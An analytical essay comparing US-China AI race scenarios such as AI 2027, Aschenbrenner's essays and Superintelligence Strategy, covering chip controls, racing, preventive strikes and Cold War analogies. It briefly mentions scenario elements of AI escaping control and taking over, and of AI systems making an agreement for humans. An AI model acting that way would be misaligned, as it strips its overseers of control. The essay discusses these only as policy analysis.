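Schmidt's AI commission had wanted to keep chip-making machines from China, but advised against sweeping controls on the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025, proposed that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that recorded where each chip went. Chips could also be built to detect which country they were in, using the timing of signals from known places, and to shut down if they had been smuggled. The main aim was to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, though the paper's example of smuggling is a shipment that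 goes through Singapore to China.

Aschenbrenner praised the export controls, but expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, which would favour China. *AI 2027* predicted that China would continue to struggle to get enough chips. That prediction has been more accurate so far, although some Chinese companies can now train competitive models on Chinese chips.

**A close race makes everyone less careful.** Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had used a mathematical model to show how this could happen, and Allan Dafoe had listed it as a question to investigate. Aschenbrenner treats it as settled and uses it as an argument for winning. He writes that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to make its systems safe, but with a two-month lead it could not stop at all.

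Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead over China would give the United States time for safety work. *AI 2027* includes one scene that supports this argument and another that undermines it. The committee votes to keep using the AI system Agent-4 partly because DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is only two months behind. But when the gap grows to three months and China asks for a pause, the Americans become less cautious. Leaders with a longer lead would still have to choose to spend the time on safety, and Aschenbrenner gives no strong reason to think they would.

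*AI 2027* also shows how the trailing country might behave. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders suspect that their AI is unsafe but adopt an unproven remedy because they cannot risk falling further behind. The 2022 model that Dafoe helped to build had predicted that a very hostile state in that position would cut corners on safety.

**A coming shift in power tempts a rival to strike first.** In 2018, Dafoe listed preventive war among the dangers of advanced AI. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to destroy an enemy's data centres before the enemy's lead becomes permanent, and in *AI 2027* both governments consider an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose using the threat of attack as a deterrent. They want each government to know that the other is ready to strike, so that neither risks provoking an attack.

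Their historical evidence for this is mixed. They mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States did not attack, despite its overwhelming advantage in nuclear weapons, and let a hostile China test its first bomb in October 1964. Governments may consider preventive attacks much more often than they carry them out.

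### What the later authors added

The later scenarios differed most from the earlier writing in how soon they expected AGI. Lee did not expect human-level AI within twenty years, and the AI commission thought the necessary breakthroughs were decades away. Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year, although its team members' median estimates were somewhat later.

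A short deadline explains many of the other differences. A government that expects the contest to last decades can train engineers, change its visa rules and help hospitals adopt new software, but one that expects it to be over in three years will look for measures that work quickly, such as chip controls, counter-espionage and sabotage. If the deadline is wrong, much of the later advice loses its justification.

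The idea that AI would take over AI research was older. Bostrom had analysed it and Max Tegmark had written a story about it, but neither made it part of a US–China race. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They write that even if bottlenecks reduced the overall speedup to tenfold, ten years of progress would take one year, and a rival a few months behind would in effect be several years behind.

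*AI 2027* put dates on this process. In its scenario, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so tripling algorithmic progress would double the overall pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was also a doubling, about three months ahead of the scenario. That estimate is uncertain and covers well-defined tasks at one company. The scenario's later increases in the pace of algorithmic progress, to 10 times in June 2027 and 50 times in September, are much more speculative.

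The theft of model weights was also new. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Stolen weights are therefore a finished product, unlike the atomic bomb design that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, whose factories still had to make the plutonium. In *AI 2027*, spies use an insider's password to steal about three terabytes of weights from 25 servers at once, taking a small piece from each so that the traffic does not stand out. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

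Even with the stolen model, DeepCent's research goes only half as fast as OpenBrain's, because DeepCent has fewer chips to run it on. Aschenbrenner worries more about theft, because he thinks China could start its own rapid cycle of AI improving AI and overtake the United States by being less careful.

### What they dropped

Later scenarios dropped Lee's argument that China had an advantage in data. In *AI 2027*, the models produce much of their own training material, so Chinese consumer data isn't needed. Lee's doubts about AGI were dropped too, along with his view that the contest could have several winners. His worry about jobs survived. In *AI 2027*, Americans hate AI largely because it takes their jobs, but fear of China keeps the government from slowing down, a dilemma Lee had described in 2018.

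The AI commission had called adopting AI "a slog". In *AI 2027*, procurement rules slow the Pentagon down in 2026, but by 2028 superintelligent AI is telling workers through their phones how to convert car factories, and the robot industry is heading for a million machines a month. The scenario acknowledges that no industry has ever converted its factories so fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* kept more of the older view. It predicts that a country's success in adopting AI will help determine its strength, and devotes a third of its strategy to competitiveness, including domestic chip plants and easier immigration for AI scientists.

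The AI commission had also argued against barring most Chinese students. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses some of its foreign staff to a security clearance rule, but this hardly matters because AI does most of the work. A government that copied the rule before AI could replace those researchers would hurt itself.

Dafoe had left open whether rivals could cooperate, and listed conditions that would help. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on AI safety is "fanciful". He points out that American and Soviet negotiators in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could win by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating once. This is a good argument, but it depends entirely on the claim that such a short lead is decisive. If followers can catch up, a country could survive a rival breaking the treaty.

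Hendrycks and his co-authors also dismiss a voluntary pause, because they think militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check that militaries had stopped. *AI 2027* takes treaties more seriously and discusses how each side might verify one. But in both endings, people fail to reach an agreement and AI systems then make one for them.

Countries other than the United States and China have far less influence in the later scenarios than in the earlier writing. In *2034*, India comes out of the war as the strongest power. In *AI 2027*, it joins European leaders, Israel, Russia and China at summits to demand a pause, and the United States ignores the demand. Taiwan matters in the later scenarios mainly as the source of the chips.

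### How strong are the links?

Two texts can share an idea because one author had read the other text, because the same person worked on both, or because both drew on something else. The *AI 2027* team cites *Superintelligence Strategy* and a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe on how the balance between attack and defence changes as investment grows. The team interprets the 2019 paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favour defenders against hackers.

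| Connection | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast to *AI 2027* | Same author, and *AI 2027* describes the forecast | Strong |
| Dafoe's work to *AI 2027* | A citation, though of another paper than his agenda | Firm but narrow |
| Bostrom's decisive advantage to *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo wrote about it in 2019 | Fairly strong |
| Schmidt's AI commission to *Superintelligence Strategy* | Schmidt worked on both | Moderate |
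| Schmidt's AI commission to Aschenbrenner | Similar claims | Resemblance only |
| Aschenbrenner to the call for a Manhattan Project | Same comparison, five months apart | Resemblance only |
| War novels to any of the four | Similar events | Weak |
| Lee to any of the four | A contest between the same two countries | Weak |

The clearest connection is Kokotajlo, whose co-authors adopted the period-by-period method he had used in 2021. According to the AI Futures Project's staff list, he had also worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI too, which is a reason not to treat the two scenarios as independent forecasts that agree.

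Schmidt is a weaker connection than his name suggests because his position changed. In January 2025 the organisation he chairs called for national programmes to reach AGI before China, but in March he argued that such a programme would invite sabotage. Wang changed his tone just as quickly, having taken out his newspaper advertisement about winning "the AI War" only two months before the paper appeared.

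The paper does draw on earlier warnings about racing. It quotes the line "superiority is not synonymous with security" from a 2018 CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary. It also refers to the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power alarms an established one. Graham Allison popularized the phrase, and the AI commission had cited an article by Allison and Schmidt as evidence of China's strength.

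Aschenbrenner does not name Lee, Bostrom, Dafoe or the AI commission in his two essays on China and the government project, but they may still have influenced him. He may well have picked up the AI commission's arguments in conversation, though nobody can show that from the text. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, any of whom could have contributed an idea that went uncited.

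### Could they all have borrowed from the Cold War?

Many of these assumptions could have come from the history of the atomic bomb rather than from earlier writing on AI. That history includes two superpowers, a secret government project, spies who stole the results, a scarce material that governments tried to control, and generals who wanted to strike first.

The later authors borrow openly from nuclear and Cold War history. Aschenbrenner compares the concentration of chip factories in Taiwan to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. He models his alliance of democracies on the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt to develop the atomic bomb together. Hendrycks and his co-authors model their whole strategy on nuclear deterrence. In *AI 2027*, the president's policy is "We win, they lose", Ronald Reagan's description of how the Cold War should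 end. The earlier writers had done the same. Dafoe discussed the 1946 plan for an atomic agency, and Schmidt's commission borrowed an argument from Henry Kissinger.

So the Cold War probably explains the scenarios' two powers, state-run project and temptation to strike first better than direct borrowing does. It explains the fear of careless racing less well. Governments took risks with nuclear weapons, but people usually feared that the enemy would use its bombs, not that their own would escape and take over. The idea that a smaller lead makes developers less careful with a machine that could turn on them comes from the safety researchers, even in scenarios that don't cite them.

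The Cold War also gives little support to the belief that the winner of a race gains a lasting advantage. The American monopoly on the bomb was brief and gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear history as proof that a country can win first and then offer everyone else a deal. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, long after the monopoly had ended. That makes it a better precedent for an agreement between two armed rivals than for a deal offered by a winner.

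### What the authors have said since

The scenario writers have said more about dates than about China. The *AI 2027* team has revised its estimates several times, and the notes it added to the scenario in 2025 are about when AGI will arrive, not how the two governments will behave. The team also promised policy recommendations quite different from either of the scenario's endings.

Aschenbrenner set up an investment firm focused on AGI around the time he published his essays. Like Lee, he stood to gain if people believed his forecast, though that does not make it wrong. In June 2025 Wang left Scale AI to run a new superintelligence laboratory at Meta. He had just co-written a paper that objected to a government bid for domination. His move does not contradict that objection, but he and his co-authors had also described the largest companies' efforts as AI Manhattan Projects already under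 way.

Schmidt most clearly reconsidered the rivalry. In August 2025 he and the researcher Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI and that the United States could fall behind China in using existing AI.
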